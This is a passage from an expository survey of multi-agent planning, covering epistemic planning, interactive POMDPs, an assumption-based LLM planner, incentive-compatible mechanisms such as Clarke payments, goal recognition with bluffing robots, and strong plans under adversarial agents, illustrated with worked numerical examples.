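Private actions can also give other agents false beliefs. If the father phones an employee at office 1, an employee at office 2 will still believe that he hasn't called anybody. Bolander's fuller model allows for this.

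### Whether a plan exists

A STRIPS problem with n facts has at most 2ⁿ states, so a planner could in principle check them all. An epistemic problem can have infinitely many, because states with the same physical facts can differ in what the agents know about each other, what they know about that knowledge, and so on.

As a result, no program can correctly decide for every epistemic planning problem whether a plan exists. Bolander reports that the problem is undecidable even with two agents, no common knowledge and actions that change only what agents know. A program that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find a solution if there is one, but if there is none, it may never stop. Restricting the problem makes it decidable:

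| Restriction | Difficulty of deciding whether a plan without branches exists |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Preconditions concern only physical facts | Decidable, but the known upper limit on the time needed is a tower of n + 1 exponentials for a goal with n levels of nested knowledge |
| The same, and actions change only knowledge | PSPACE-complete, the same class as ordinary STRIPS planning |
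| The same, with only certain types of action, such as public and private announcements | NP-complete |

The restriction on preconditions rules out some ordinary actions. In Bolander's model of a phone call, the employee answers "yes" only if she knows that the present is at her office. This is a condition on her knowledge, so the restricted problem cannot include it. A designer could require only that the present is at her office, but the planner might then produce a plan that relies on an answer from somebody who doesn't know the present is there.

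Working planners compromise on the beliefs, actions and plans they can handle. *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2018) presents MEPK, a planner that accepts nested beliefs in the initial state, the goal and the actions, and can produce plans that branch according to what agents observe. Two earlier planners translated problems into classical planning, and neither could produce branching plans. One also required every action to be public, and the other limited the depth of nested beliefs and could not represent a belief that one of two things is true.

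In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, two agents start in the middle of a row of three rooms, and each of two boxes is in one of the outer rooms. Agent 1 must locate box 1, and agent 2 must locate box 2. Four actions are enough. Agent 1 goes left, looks for box 1, looks for box 2, and tells agent 2 whether box 2 is there. If a box is not in the left room, it must be in the right one. Agent 2 doesn't have to move, but it depends on agent 1 to look for a box that agent 1 doesn't need. The planner can rely on that help because the two agents' aims are parts of a single goal.

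MEPK supports common knowledge only of fixed physical facts, such as that each box is in exactly one room. When agent 1 tells agent 2 where a box is, the location should become common knowledge between them. Huang and colleagues approximate this with a few levels of nested knowledge: agent 2 knows the location, agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows, and agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows. A plan that depends on a deeper level might fail.

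Fabiano found in 2021 that most search-based epistemic planners restricted the problem, for example by limiting the depth of nested beliefs. Existing languages for describing actions could not fully handle trust, dishonesty or deception. His project aimed to let users define new types of action and agents with different attitudes, such as distrust.

### Helping without a request

In implicit coordination, agents have a joint goal but don't agree on a plan in advance. They coordinate by observing each other's actions and announcements. In Bolander's example, the father phones the employee at office 1 and tells her that he wants the present. The example assumes that she is altruistic and adopts his goal. She knows that the present is at office 2, that he doesn't know this, and that he needs to know it, so she tells him even though he hasn't asked.

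The father and the employee also need to know about each other's knowledge of the goal. Suppose that the employee has to check the shelves and call back, while the father decides whether to wait at home or drive to office 1:

- If the employee doesn't know that he wants the present, she has no reason to call.
- If she knows but he doesn't realise that she knows, he has no reason to wait for a call, so he drives to office 1.
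- If he realises this but she doesn't know that he does, she may expect him to have left already, and not call.

The same problem can arise at any higher level. A plan may need only the first few levels, but common knowledge of the goal rules out the problem at every level.

Bolander's definition of an epistemic planning problem contains one goal, which is separate from the possible worlds. The agents can be uncertain about which world is the actual one, but the model cannot represent uncertainty about what they are trying to achieve. Whenever all the agents plan for that goal, the assumption that goals are shared is therefore part of the problem's definition.

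To represent uncertainty about goals, a designer has to let each agent's goal vary between worlds, as other facts can. If the present could be in either of two places and the employee may or may not want to help, the father has four worlds to consider. If he is also unsure whether she thinks he wants the present, he has more than four.

This uncertainty changes what he can learn from her behaviour. Suppose that both of them expect him to try office 1 first, so a helpful employee calls only if the present is at office 2. If the father knows that she is helpful, silence tells him that it is at office 1. Now suppose that there is only a 1/2 chance that she is helpful, that an unhelpful employee never calls, and that the present is equally likely to be at either office whatever she is like. She stays silent with probability 1/2 because the present is at office 1, and with probability 1/4 because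 it is at office 2 and she is unhelpful. After silence, the probability that it is at office 1 is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

### Models of agents that have models

Interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi developed in the early 2000s, build uncertainty about goals into the planning model. In a POMDP, the single-agent version of the Dec-POMDP, the agent has a reward function and sees only part of the state. In the interactive version, agent A is uncertain about both the physical state and the other agent, B. A assigns probabilities to several candidate models of B, each with its own beliefs and reward function. It uses the models to predict what B will do and updates their probabilities as it observes more.

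Each candidate model of B may contain models of A, which in turn contain models of B. The designer sets a maximum level to end this nesting. A level-0 agent has no model of the other agent's reasoning, a level-1 agent models the other as level 0, and so on.

More levels don't always lead to better decisions. Recall the two robots at the narrow doorway, where only one can go through at a time. Suppose a level-0 robot always drives ahead. A level-1 robot expects this and waits. A level-2 robot expects the other to wait, so it drives ahead. Two level-1 robots therefore both wait, and two level-2 robots block each other.

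The number of combinations also grows quickly with each level of nesting. If agent A considers five models of agent B, each of which has five models of A, each of which has five models of B, A must consider 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. If each set of beliefs could go with either of two goals, each level has ten candidates and the total rises to 1,000.

The candidates can also multiply over time. If B makes one of two observations at each step and A cannot see which, every candidate splits into two versions with different beliefs. After ten steps, one candidate could become 1,024, although some versions may be similar enough to merge.

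### Language models that plan with assumptions

Language-model agents can avoid these calculations by considering only a few assumptions that seem relevant. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents PCE, a system for agents that do household tasks together. Each agent sees only part of the house. An agent that sends a message uses time it could have spent on a physical action, and the message arrives one step later.

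PCE chooses an action in three stages:

1. The planner, a language model, considers the available actions and writes out its reasoning.
2. The composer finds the assumptions in that reasoning and arranges them in a decision tree. Each branch assumes that something is true or false and ends in an action.
3. The evaluator scores each branch.

The score is the estimated probability that the branch's assumptions hold, multiplied by how much the action would then help, minus a weighted cost:

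U = L × G − λC

In Seo and colleagues' example, an agent is looking for food, including a cupcake. The first assumption in the tree is that the food is in the living room. If that is true, the agent should search there. If it is false, the agent's partner, Bob, may know where the cupcake is, so the agent should send him a message.

Suppose λ is 0.5. Searching the living room has a likelihood of 0.5, a gain of 0.8 and a cost of 0.6, so its score is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Asking Bob has a likelihood of 0.3, a gain of 0.9 and a cost of 0.1, so its score is 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.22, and the agent should ask Bob.

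Seo and colleagues tested PCE on two sets of simulated household tasks with three language models, including the small open models GPT-OSS:20B and Gemma3:4B. They report that it succeeded more often and worked more efficiently than systems that rely on frequent messages, while using a similar amount of text. People who worked with PCE agents also found the agents' communication more efficient and trustworthy. However, the probabilities and gains are a language model's estimates, used because calculating true probabilities would be intractable.

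Seo and colleagues use a Dec-POMDP, and every agent starts with the same goal in its memory. The agents are uncertain about where objects are and what their partners know or intend to do next, but not about what their partners ultimately want.

In the cupcake example, the score for asking Bob is based on the assumption that he will help if he can. Suppose there is only a 1/2 chance that he shares the goal, and that otherwise he wants the cupcake for himself and won't answer. The likelihood that asking him will work falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and its score falls to 0.135 − 0.05 = 0.085. Searching the living room still scores 0.1, so the agent should now search there instead of asking Bob.

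## Finding out what another agent wants

The agent looking for a cupcake would plan better if it knew whether Bob wanted it for himself. It could ask him, or watch what he does and infer which goal would explain it. Planners for a team can usually trust the answers. *An overview of incentive contracting* (Kraus, 1996) points out that bidders in the contract net volunteer correct information about what they can do, because all the agents share a goal. But a manager who hires self-interested agents has to design a procedure that gives them a reason to be honest.

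### Lies about work

*Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) studies when agents gain by lying about their goals. A task-oriented domain is a tuple ⟨T, A, c⟩, where T is the set of possible tasks, A is the list of agents and c(X) is the cost to one agent of doing all the tasks in X. Adding tasks never lowers the cost. Each agent can do its own tasks alone and without interference, so the agents' goals never conflict. They negotiate only to save work by redistributing tasks. An agent's utility from a deal is the cost of its original tasks minus the cost of the tasks it ends up with.

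The main example is a pair of postal robots that start and finish at the post office and can swap letters before they leave. Only the distance they walk costs anything. Neither robot knows what letters the other has, so both declare their letters and then choose the deal that maximises the product of their apparent savings. A robot can lie in three ways:

- It can hide a letter.
- It can invent a phantom letter, which it could not produce if the other robot asked for it.
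- It can invent a decoy letter, which it could write on the spot if necessary.

Suppose both robots have letters for the same two houses, which are 1 unit and 2 units from the post office in opposite directions. Each robot alone would walk 2 + 4 = 6 units. If they split the work, the robot that goes to the near house walks 2 and saves 4, and the robot that goes to the far house walks 4 and saves 2. Honest robots choose at random who goes where, so each saves 3 on average.

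Robot 1 can guarantee itself the short trip by hiding its letter for the near house. It then appears to need only the far trip, which costs 4. Sending it to the far house would save it nothing, so the product of the savings would be 0. If robot 1 instead delivers robot 2's letter to the near house, each robot appears to save 2, and the product is 4. Robot 1 takes the hidden letter along, so it actually saves 4.

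Robot 1 can also gain by declaring a phantom letter, one that does not exist. It claims to have a letter for a third house, 3 units beyond the near one. Robot 2 would have to walk 8 units to get there and back, more than the 6 it would walk alone, so it refuses to go that way. Robot 1 therefore gets the near side and robot 2 gets the far house. Robot 1 walks only to the near house and back, and again saves 4 units. Robot 2 cannot check whether robot 1 delivered a letter to the third house.

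Both lies succeed because there are only a few ways to divide the letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's remedy is an all-or-nothing deal, in which one robot carries everything and a weighted lottery decides which. The robots can set the odds so that their declared letters give them equal average savings. In this example, both lies now leave robot 1 worse off:

| What robot 1 declares | Chance that it carries everything | Its real average saving |
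|---|---|---|
| Both its letters | 1/2 | 3 |
| Only the far letter | 1/3 | 2⅔ |
| Both letters and the phantom | 3/4 | 1½ |

If robot 1 hides the near letter and the lottery sends robot 2, robot 1 still has to walk 2 units to deliver the hidden letter. If robot 1 invents a phantom letter, it has claimed more work and must accept a larger share of the total. There is also a 1/4 chance that robot 2 has to carry all the letters and asks for the phantom one.

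Whether all-or-nothing deals always prevent lying depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein define three classes of domain. In this table, which gives results for two agents, each class includes the ones below it.

| Class | Condition on costs | Examples | Lies under all-or-nothing deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y) | Postal rounds on any street map | Hiding never pays, a phantom doesn't pay if the penalty for discovery is high enough, and a decoy can pay |
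| Concave | c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X) whenever Y includes X | Postal rounds on streets without loops, queries to a shared database | No lie pays |
| Modular | c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y) | Faxes, with a separate charge for connecting to each destination | No lie pays |

In a concave domain, an extra task never adds more work to a set of tasks than to a smaller part of that set. Street maps with loops can break this rule, which can let a robot gain by declaring decoy tasks. In one example, the streets form a ring seven blocks long with a shortcut across it. Robot 1's own round uses the shortcut and is 6 blocks long. Robot 2's is 4 blocks long, and one robot could deliver everything by walking the 7 blocks of the ring. If both robots were honest, each would save 1.5 blocks.

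Robot 1 now pretends to have a letter for a house on the shortcut. The extra stop doesn't lengthen its own round, but it adds 2 to the ring, so the whole job appears to require a walk of 9. The robots agree on a lottery that seems to save each of them only 0.5. But when robot 1 carries everything, it skips the decoy and walks 7, so it actually saves 1.72 on average. If the job falls to robot 2, robot 1 can quickly write the missing letter. Robot 1 only needs to know that its own round is longer than robot 2's to construct a decoy that may help it and can't hurt it.

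The guarantee for concave domains is strong because it covers any combination of the three lies and needs no money. But it requires that both agents know and share the cost function, that the lottery is binding, and that the agents care only about average cost. If the lottery can also be over other ways of dividing the tasks, an agent can gain by hiding a task, even in a modular domain. The guarantee also doesn't cover agents whose goals conflict, such as R1 and R2 with their one van.

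### Payments that make honesty the best policy

In the van example, R1 would gain 3 from the northern trip and R2 would gain 1 from the southern one, after subtracting the trip's cost of 3. A dispatcher who wants the highest total should send the van north. But if R2 claims that its delivery is worth 9, its apparent gain is 9 − 3 = 6, and the dispatcher sends the van south.

The dispatcher can remove the incentive to misreport with a Clarke payment, under which each agent pays for the loss that its report causes the others. If R2's claim sends the van south, R1 loses the 3 it would otherwise have gained, so R2 must pay 3. The delivery's true value to R2 is only 1 after the cost of the trip, so R2 ends with 1 − 3 = −2. If R2 had reported honestly, it would have paid nothing and ended with 0.

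R1 has no reason to lie either. When both robots are honest, R1 wins the trip and pays 1, the value R2 loses by not getting it, so R1 is left with 2. Claiming a higher value wouldn't change R1's payment, and claiming a value low enough to lose the trip would leave it with 0.

The same argument works for any number of agents and options. If the dispatcher chooses option x, agent i ends up with

vᵢ(x) + Σ rⱼ(x) − Σ rⱼ(x₋ᵢ), summed over the other agents j

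where vᵢ is the agent's true benefit, rⱼ is the benefit that agent j reports, and x₋ᵢ is the option that would have won without agent i. Agent i cannot affect the last sum. The rest is the total that the dispatcher maximises if agent i reports its true benefit, so no other report can give the agent a better result. This holds whatever the other agents report, which means that agent i doesn't have to guess whether they are honest.

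The method comes from the economist Edward Clarke. In *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) proposed it as a way for programs to make joint decisions with less negotiation. Each agent gives every option a positive or negative score, and the option with the highest total wins. An agent pays only if its vote changes the result. In their example, five agents choose among three options and the third wins. Without agent 2, the first option would have scored 17 and the third 5, so agent 2 pays the difference of 12.

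Payments, or something that plays the same role, are hard to avoid if agents are to have no reason to misreport their preferences. Ephrati and Rosenschein cite a theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite that if a rule chooses among three or more options without payments, and no agent can ever gain by misreporting its preferences, the rule must follow the wishes of one particular agent.

R1's payment of 1 must also go to somebody who has no part in the decision, which leaves the two robots together poorer by 1. If the dispatcher gave the payment to R2 as compensation, R2 could claim a gain of 2.9, and R1 would still win the trip but have to pay R2 2.9. Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest dividing agents into separate voting groups and paying each group's taxes to agents outside it. They expect this loss to shrink as groups grow, because a single vote is then less likely to change the outcome.

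Agents can defeat the method by acting together. Suppose a third robot, R3, would also gain 1 from the southern trip. If all the robots report honestly, north wins by 3 to 2. If R2 and R3 each claim a gain of 10, south wins by 20 to 3. South would still win by 10 to 3 without either R2 or R3, so neither changes the result alone and neither pays. R2 and R3 each gain 1, and R1 loses 3.

The guarantee of honesty covers the vote but not related decisions, such as how to divide the work. If the agents that value an option most must do most of the work, they have a reason to understate its value, so Ephrati and Rosenschein fix each agent's share in advance. Agents can also have a reason to lie when there is no vote. If a program instead picks the state that satisfies the most declared conditions, an agent can favour the state it prefers by declaring extra conditions which that state happens to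 meet.

Someone also has to collect the debts, and an agent might keep joining new groups to avoid paying. *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents*, a follow-up paper, lists two more drawbacks: agents must reveal their preferences, and a central agent must count the votes.

### Honest reports over time

A Clarke payment settles one decision, but many plans depend on information that changes as the agents act. Cavallo, Parkes and Singh give the example of a taxi company in *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (2012, first presented in 2006). A dispatcher wants to assign cabs to customers to maximize total profit, but only a cab's driver knows where it is. A driver might falsely claim to be near a customer to get the fare.

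In their first scheme, the dispatcher does the following at every step:

1. It asks each driver for their current state.
2. It chooses the joint action that would be best if all the reports were true.
3. It pays each driver the total that the other drivers earn in that step.

Suppose three drivers earn 10, 20 and 0 in one step. The dispatcher pays them 20, 10 and 30, so each ends up with 30, the group's total. The payments give self-interested drivers a shared goal of making the total as high as possible, which the dispatcher can do only if their reports are true. But the payments cost the dispatcher 60, twice what the drivers earned. With *n* drivers, the cost is *n* − 1 times their total earnings.

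A second scheme recovers this money by charging each driver a fixed amount per step. The charge depends on what the others can expect to earn from the starting state, so nothing the driver reports later can change it. On average, the payments and charges cancel out.

They may not cancel out for a particular driver. In one example, agent 2 earns 0.4 per step. Agent 1 will earn either 1 or 0 in every future step, with equal probability, so agent 2's charge is 0.5. If agent 1 earns 1, agent 2 ends up with 0.4 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.9 per step. If agent 1 earns 0, agent 2 ends up with 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1 and would rather leave. Honest reporting is still agent 2's best policy while it stays, but somebody may have to prevent it from leaving.

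These results depend on strong assumptions. The planner must be able to impose joint actions and payments. It must also have a correct model of how each agent's actions affect that agent's state and rewards, so it already knows what the agents want and has to ask only about their current states. All the agents must discount future rewards at the same rate, since an impatient agent might prefer a different plan from the one that is best for the group. Honesty is an equilibrium, which means it is each agent's best policy if the others are honest too. This is a weaker guarantee than a single Clarke vote gives.

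Even when agents report truthfully, finding the best joint plan is usually impractical because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Cavallo and colleagues describe an exception in which only one agent can act at a time and the others' states don't change while they wait, as with jobs queuing for a server. The planner can then score each agent separately and always let the one with the highest score act. In a version where the agents are still learning how rewarding their own actions are, they also report their initial beliefs, so the planner no longer needs correct models.

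### Inferring a goal from behaviour

An observer can't see an agent's goal directly, but can look for the goal that would explain the agent's actions. Researchers call this goal recognition. Older methods compare the actions with a library of known plans. Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with a planner, which can compute what an agent with each possible goal would do.

*Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022) defines a goal recognition problem as a tuple ⟨P, 𝒢, O, Pr⟩. P is a planning problem without its goal, 𝒢 is the set of goals the agent might have, O is the sequence of observed actions, and Pr is the probability of each goal before the observer has seen anything. The solution is a new probability for each goal.

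Inverse planning is a closely related method that treats the agent as a planner and reasons backwards from its actions to its goal. It needs a model of how likely an agent with a given goal is to take each action. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which actions become less likely as they waste more effort:

P(a | g) = exp(−β Δ(a, g)) / Σ exp(−β Δ(a′, g)), summed over all available actions a′

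Δ(a, g) is the extra cost of starting with action a when the goal is g, compared with the best plan for g. The parameter β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking a best action. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

P(g | a) = P(g) P(a | g) / Σ P(g′) P(a | g′), summed over all listed goals g′

Suppose a robot is standing in the middle of a corridor with a kitchen at the left end and a workshop at the right. It can step left or right, and the observer thinks that both destinations are equally likely. The robot steps left. This costs nothing extra if it is going to the kitchen. If it is going to the workshop, it has wasted one step and needs another to get back, so the extra cost is 2. With β = 1, the probability that it is going to the kitchen is

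e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻²) = 1 / 1.135 ≈ 88%

After a second step to the left, the probability is about 98%. These figures depend on β, which the observer has to estimate. With β = 0.5, a single step to the left would make the kitchen only 73% likely.

The calculation also assumes that the robot is nearly rational, meaning that it usually avoids wasted effort. *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) describes Ramírez and Geffner's method as similarly assuming that the agent minimises its costs in a domain the observer knows. Suppose the robot wants the workshop but wrongly believes that it is on the left. It will walk left, just as a robot looking for the kitchen would. To avoid mistaking its goal for the kitchen, the observer has to consider what the robot believes as well as what it wants, and the number of candidates multiplies as it does with nested beliefs.

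Another premise is that the agent's true goal is on the list. *An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) makes this part of the definition by requiring the set of possible goals to include the agent's actual, hidden one. Suppose the robot is really heading for an unlisted goal, a charging point just outside the kitchen door. After the robot takes two steps to the left, the observer will still be 98% sure that its goal is the kitchen, because the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1. Seeing more steps to the left will make the observer more confident without revealing the mistake.

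### Agents that know someone is watching

The calculation also assumes that the robot chooses its steps to reach its destination and not to influence whoever is watching. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) distinguishes three situations. In keyhole recognition, the agent doesn't know that anybody is trying to recognise its goal. In intended recognition, it knows, and in obstructed recognition, it knows and deliberately interferes. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), the vast majority of methods at the time assumed the keyhole case.

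A robot that knows about the observer can exploit the formula. Suppose it wants to hide that it is going to the workshop, so it steps left. The observer now puts the chance that the robot is going to the kitchen at 88%. Under the Boltzmann model, a robot bound for the workshop would step left only 12% of the time, by mistake, but a deceptive robot does it on purpose every time.

The bluff adds 2 units to the robot's walk, and its effect soon fades. When the robot turns round, its first step to the right brings the probability back to 50%, and the second reduces it to 12%. The robot should therefore bluff only if a moment's confusion is worth more to it than 2 units of walking.

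An agent can also hide its goal for most of a journey without taking a longer route. Suppose the robot starts in an open hall, moves one square at a time, and can go north, east or west. The kitchen is five squares north and three west, and the workshop is five squares north and three east. If the robot walks north first, it stays on a shortest route to both rooms, so the probabilities stay at 50% for five steps. It reveals its goal only when it turns, with three of its eight steps left.

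An observer that suspects a bluff can allow for it, but its evidence becomes weaker. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that the robot in the corridor is a bluffer whose first step is always away from its goal. A robot going to the kitchen would then step left with probability 0.44, and one going to the workshop with probability 0.56. A step to the left therefore makes the kitchen 44% likely. It is evidence for the kitchen only if the chance of a bluffer is below about 43%.

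If the two meet repeatedly, the observer can learn the robot's habits. If the robot always bluffs by stepping left, the observer soon learns that a step left means the robot is heading for the workshop. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) points out that classical recognition methods usually deal with a single episode and don't adapt to an opponent between episodes. In its experiments, the observer is therefore a neural network that learns to recognise goals.

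Agents that know about an observer may also want to be understood. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) presents a planner for an agent watched by a friend and an adversary at once. The planner uses what each observer will see to look for a plan that keeps the adversary from identifying the true goal and leaves the friend with exactly the set of possible goals the agent wants to convey. In the open hall, a robot might go west first, which takes no extra steps and immediately shows a watching friend that it wants the kitchen. To hide its goal from an adversary who can see the same squares, it would have to go north first, so it can inform the friend and hide its goal from the adversary only if they see different things.

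The observer can also act to make goals easier to recognize. *Active Goal Recognition* combines recognition with planning, so that the observer can choose its actions partly for what they will reveal, such as walking to a spot with a better view. Goal recognition design changes the environment so that agents reveal their goals as early as possible. In the hall, the observer could put up a barrier that runs north from the robot's starting square. The robot would then have to choose a side with its first step, and each further step up the wrong side would make a bluff two steps longer.

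## Plans that work whatever the other agents do

An observer can misread a robot that bluffs or has a goal that isn't on the observer's list. A planner doesn't need to interpret other agents' behavior if it finds a plan that succeeds whatever they do. For two agents, *Anticipatory Counterplanning* defines agent 1's plan as strong if it achieves agent 1's goal alongside any sequence of actions that agent 2 could take, and weak otherwise.

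Suppose two robots must cross a river at the same time, from opposite banks. Each can take a narrow bridge or a detour. This table gives robot 1's costs, and robot 2's are the same with the roles reversed:

| | Robot 2 takes the bridge | Robot 2 takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 takes the bridge** | 10 | 1 |
| **Robot 1 takes the detour** | 5 | 5 |

Whether a plan is strong depends on the goal. If robot 1 only has to get across, both routes are strong plans. If it has to do so at a cost of at most 5, only the detour is strong. If the limit is 4, no strong plan exists.

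Classical planning assumes a static world, so it uses a weaker standard that requires a plan to work only if the other agents do nothing. If robot 2 stays still on its own bank, robot 1 should take the bridge, at a cost of 1.

Under another standard, a plan only has to work when the other agents are rational. Suppose robot 2 has to pay a toll of 6 on the bridge. The bridge would then cost it at least 7, so a rational robot 2 takes the detour, and robot 1 can cross the bridge for 1. That plan fails if robot 2 doesn't know about the toll, or is willing to pay it to get in robot 1's way. Without the toll, knowing that robot 2 is rational doesn't help robot 1, because robot 2's best route depends on which route it expects robot 1 to take.

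### What a group can guarantee

Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, applies the same idea to groups. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman write ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ to mean that the agents in group A have strategies that together bring about φ, however the remaining agents behave. The outcome φ can be that a fact eventually becomes true, or that it stays true for ever.

The formula is true if a protagonist has a winning strategy in the following game. At each step, the protagonist chooses actions for everyone in A, and then an antagonist chooses actions for everyone else. Because the antagonist chooses second, the group cannot rely on surprise.

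Alur and colleagues contrast this with "collaborative possibility". An older logic can express that a computer's processors could all cooperate so that processor *a* eventually reads a memory cell. ATL can express that *a* can guarantee this by itself. If the other processors can lock *a* out forever, the first statement can be true while the second is false.

Jamroga, in *Strategic Planning through Model Checking of ATL Formulae*, turns the procedure for checking such formulas into a planner that also returns the strategy. In his example, a rocket has to take cargo from London to Paris. Agent x can load, unload and fly the rocket, y can unload and fly it, and z can load and refuel it. If some agents try to load while others try to unload, the majority wins, and a tie leaves the cargo where it is. There are twelve possible situations:

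| Group | When it can guarantee delivery |
|---|---|
| x alone | Only if the cargo is already in Paris |
| x and y | Also if the rocket is in London with fuel, or in Paris with the cargo aboard |
| x and z | Always |

If the rocket is in London without fuel, x and y depend on z to refuel it. The pair x and z can manage without y as follows:

1. Both load the cargo, outvoting y if it tries to unload.
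2. Agent z refuels while x votes to load again, so y can achieve only a tie and the cargo stays aboard.
3. Agent x flies to Paris, which uses up the fuel.
4. Agent x unloads. Agent y cannot load cargo, and it has no fuel to fly the rocket away.

The formula describes what x and z can achieve if they act together, but not whether either of them wants to. ATL in effect assumes that the group's members cooperate fully and that all other agents oppose them in the worst possible way.

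Checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model, but the number of states usually grows exponentially with the length of the system's description. If the agents can see only part of the state, checking is undecidable in general.

A group may also care about the resources it uses. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) adds the requirement that the strategy guaranteeing the outcome also guarantee a minimum average payoff over the long run. Checking the two requirements separately is not enough, because a courier might be able to guarantee its deliveries with one strategy and low fuel use with another, but have no strategy that guarantees both.

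### Computing a strong plan

One way to find a strong plan is to treat the other agents' actions as unpredictable results of the planning agent's own actions. In an example from *Planning for Interactions among Autonomous Agents*, by Au, Kuter and Nau, agents α and β meet in a hallway, and α steps to its right. They can pass if β also steps to its right, but they still block each other if β steps to its left. The planner represents α's step as one action with two possible outcomes. Because α's next action depends on the outcome, the solution is a policy, which assigns actions to states, rather than a fixed list of actions.

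The standard method works backwards from the goal. Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, give it as follows, where T₀ is the set of goal states:

Tᵢ₊₁ = Tᵢ ∪ {s : some action possible in s has all its outcomes in Tᵢ}

The planner repeats this step until it finds no new states. A strong plan exists if the starting state is in the final set. The table applies the method to two versions of the hallway:

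| Round | States added if β may keep blocking | States added if β always gives way the second time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | α is past β | α is past β |
| 1 | The way is clear | The way is clear |
| 2 | None | β has blocked α's first step |
| 3 | | α and β have just met |

In the first version, the state where the agents meet never enters the set, so α has no strong plan. If the rule required only one outcome to be in Tᵢ, the set would contain the states from which α could succeed with luck.

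The number of outcomes can grow very quickly. Au and colleagues describe a robot delivering packages in a building where a child runs around opening and closing doors. With *n* doors, each of the robot's actions has 2ⁿ possible outcomes, or 1,024 for ten doors. Planners can avoid considering most of these outcomes separately by grouping states. When the robot is about to leave a room, its next action depends only on whether that room's door is open, so the planner can ignore the other nine.

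Grouping works less well when the other agents' positions depend on one another. In a second example, a hunter chases several prey, no two of which can occupy the same square. MBP, a planner that groups states, easily handled larger grids when there was one prey, but its running time rose sharply as Au and colleagues added more prey.

Aminof and colleagues' planner, FONDANT, stores only the smallest sets of facts from which the agent can win. This is enough because, in its model, making more facts true never removes a strong plan. In tests on 222 strong-planning problems and 47 others, FONDANT solved at least as many problems as leading planners in every domain. It was slower on small and medium problems and faster on large ones.

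In Bui and Jamroga's *Multi-Agent Planning with Planning Graph*, the opponent's actions have their own preconditions. The same shortcut fails here because an extra fact may allow the opponent to take a dangerous action.

Bui and Jamroga also compare working backwards with minimax search, which starts from the initial state and looks ahead. Their agents take turns, and the planner rates each state by three rules:

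- At the final step, a state is good if it satisfies all the goals.
- On the planning agent's turn, a state is good if at least one move leads to a good state.
- On the opponent's turn, a state is good only if every move leads to a good state.

They ran both methods on four test problems, on a computer of the late 1990s:

| Problem | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Short plan, few facts | 1 second | 1 second |
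| Short plan, many facts | 2 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Short plan, even more facts | 5 seconds | Over 10 minutes |
| Long plan, few facts | 120 seconds | 6 seconds |

Forward search can stop as soon as it finds one good move for the planning agent or one opponent move that is bad for that agent, but the number of move sequences grows with the length of the plan. Backward search handles long plans better, but slows down when there are many facts to combine.

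With costs instead of goals, minimax search finds each plan's highest possible cost and chooses the plan where that cost is lowest. At the river, the highest possible cost is 10 for the bridge and 5 for the detour, so robot 1 takes the detour.

### The case for planning for the worst

The detour guarantees robot 1 a cost of 5, even if it knows nothing about robot 2's goals or beliefs. Robot 2 cannot raise that cost by lying or bluffing. (Choosing at random wouldn't improve the guarantee. If robot 1 took the bridge with probability *p*, its average cost could be as high as 5 + 5*p*.)

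To do better, robot 1 needs a reliable prediction. If robot 2 takes the detour with probability *q*, the average cost of the bridge is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 10 = 10 − 9q

This is below 5 only if *q* is above 5/9, or about 56%. The higher the cost of a meeting on the bridge, the more confident robot 1 has to be. If the cost were 100 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above 95/99, or about 96%. Planning for the worst is therefore most attractive when failure has a very high cost and predictions are poor.

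Guarantees of this kind also hold when the system grows. Alur and colleagues point out that if a component can bring about a result by itself, a larger system that contains it can too. This doesn't follow if the component could succeed only with luck or help.

### When no safe plan exists, or it costs too much

The main objection to requiring strong plans is that they, in Bui and Jamroga's words, "seldom exist in practice". An agent that accepts only strong plans will often have no plan at all, because it rejects a plan that nearly always works just as it rejects one that never works.

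Even when a safe plan exists, it can be wasteful. If robot 2 takes the detour 90% of the time, robot 1's average cost per trip is 1.9 on the bridge, 3.1 less than on the safe detour. If both robots take the detour, their total cost is 10, although either could switch to the bridge and reduce its own cost to 1. With one robot on each route, the total would be 6.

Games provide evidence that this caution can lead to worse results. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that chooses each option a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. Au and colleagues report that in international competitions between programs, some did much better by predicting their opponents' moves. In experiments with kriegspiel, a form of chess with hidden information, a program could play better by assuming that its opponent moved at random than by using the usual minimax assumption.

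One option is to settle for a partial guarantee. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (2024) considers an agent that sometimes takes the wrong action by mistake, in an environment that may work against it. The agent chooses the strategy with the highest worst-case probability of success. Suppose one strategy succeeds 90% of the time without interference and 40% with it, while another succeeds 70% of the time without interference and 60% with it. The agent chooses the second because its worst case is 60% rather than 40%.

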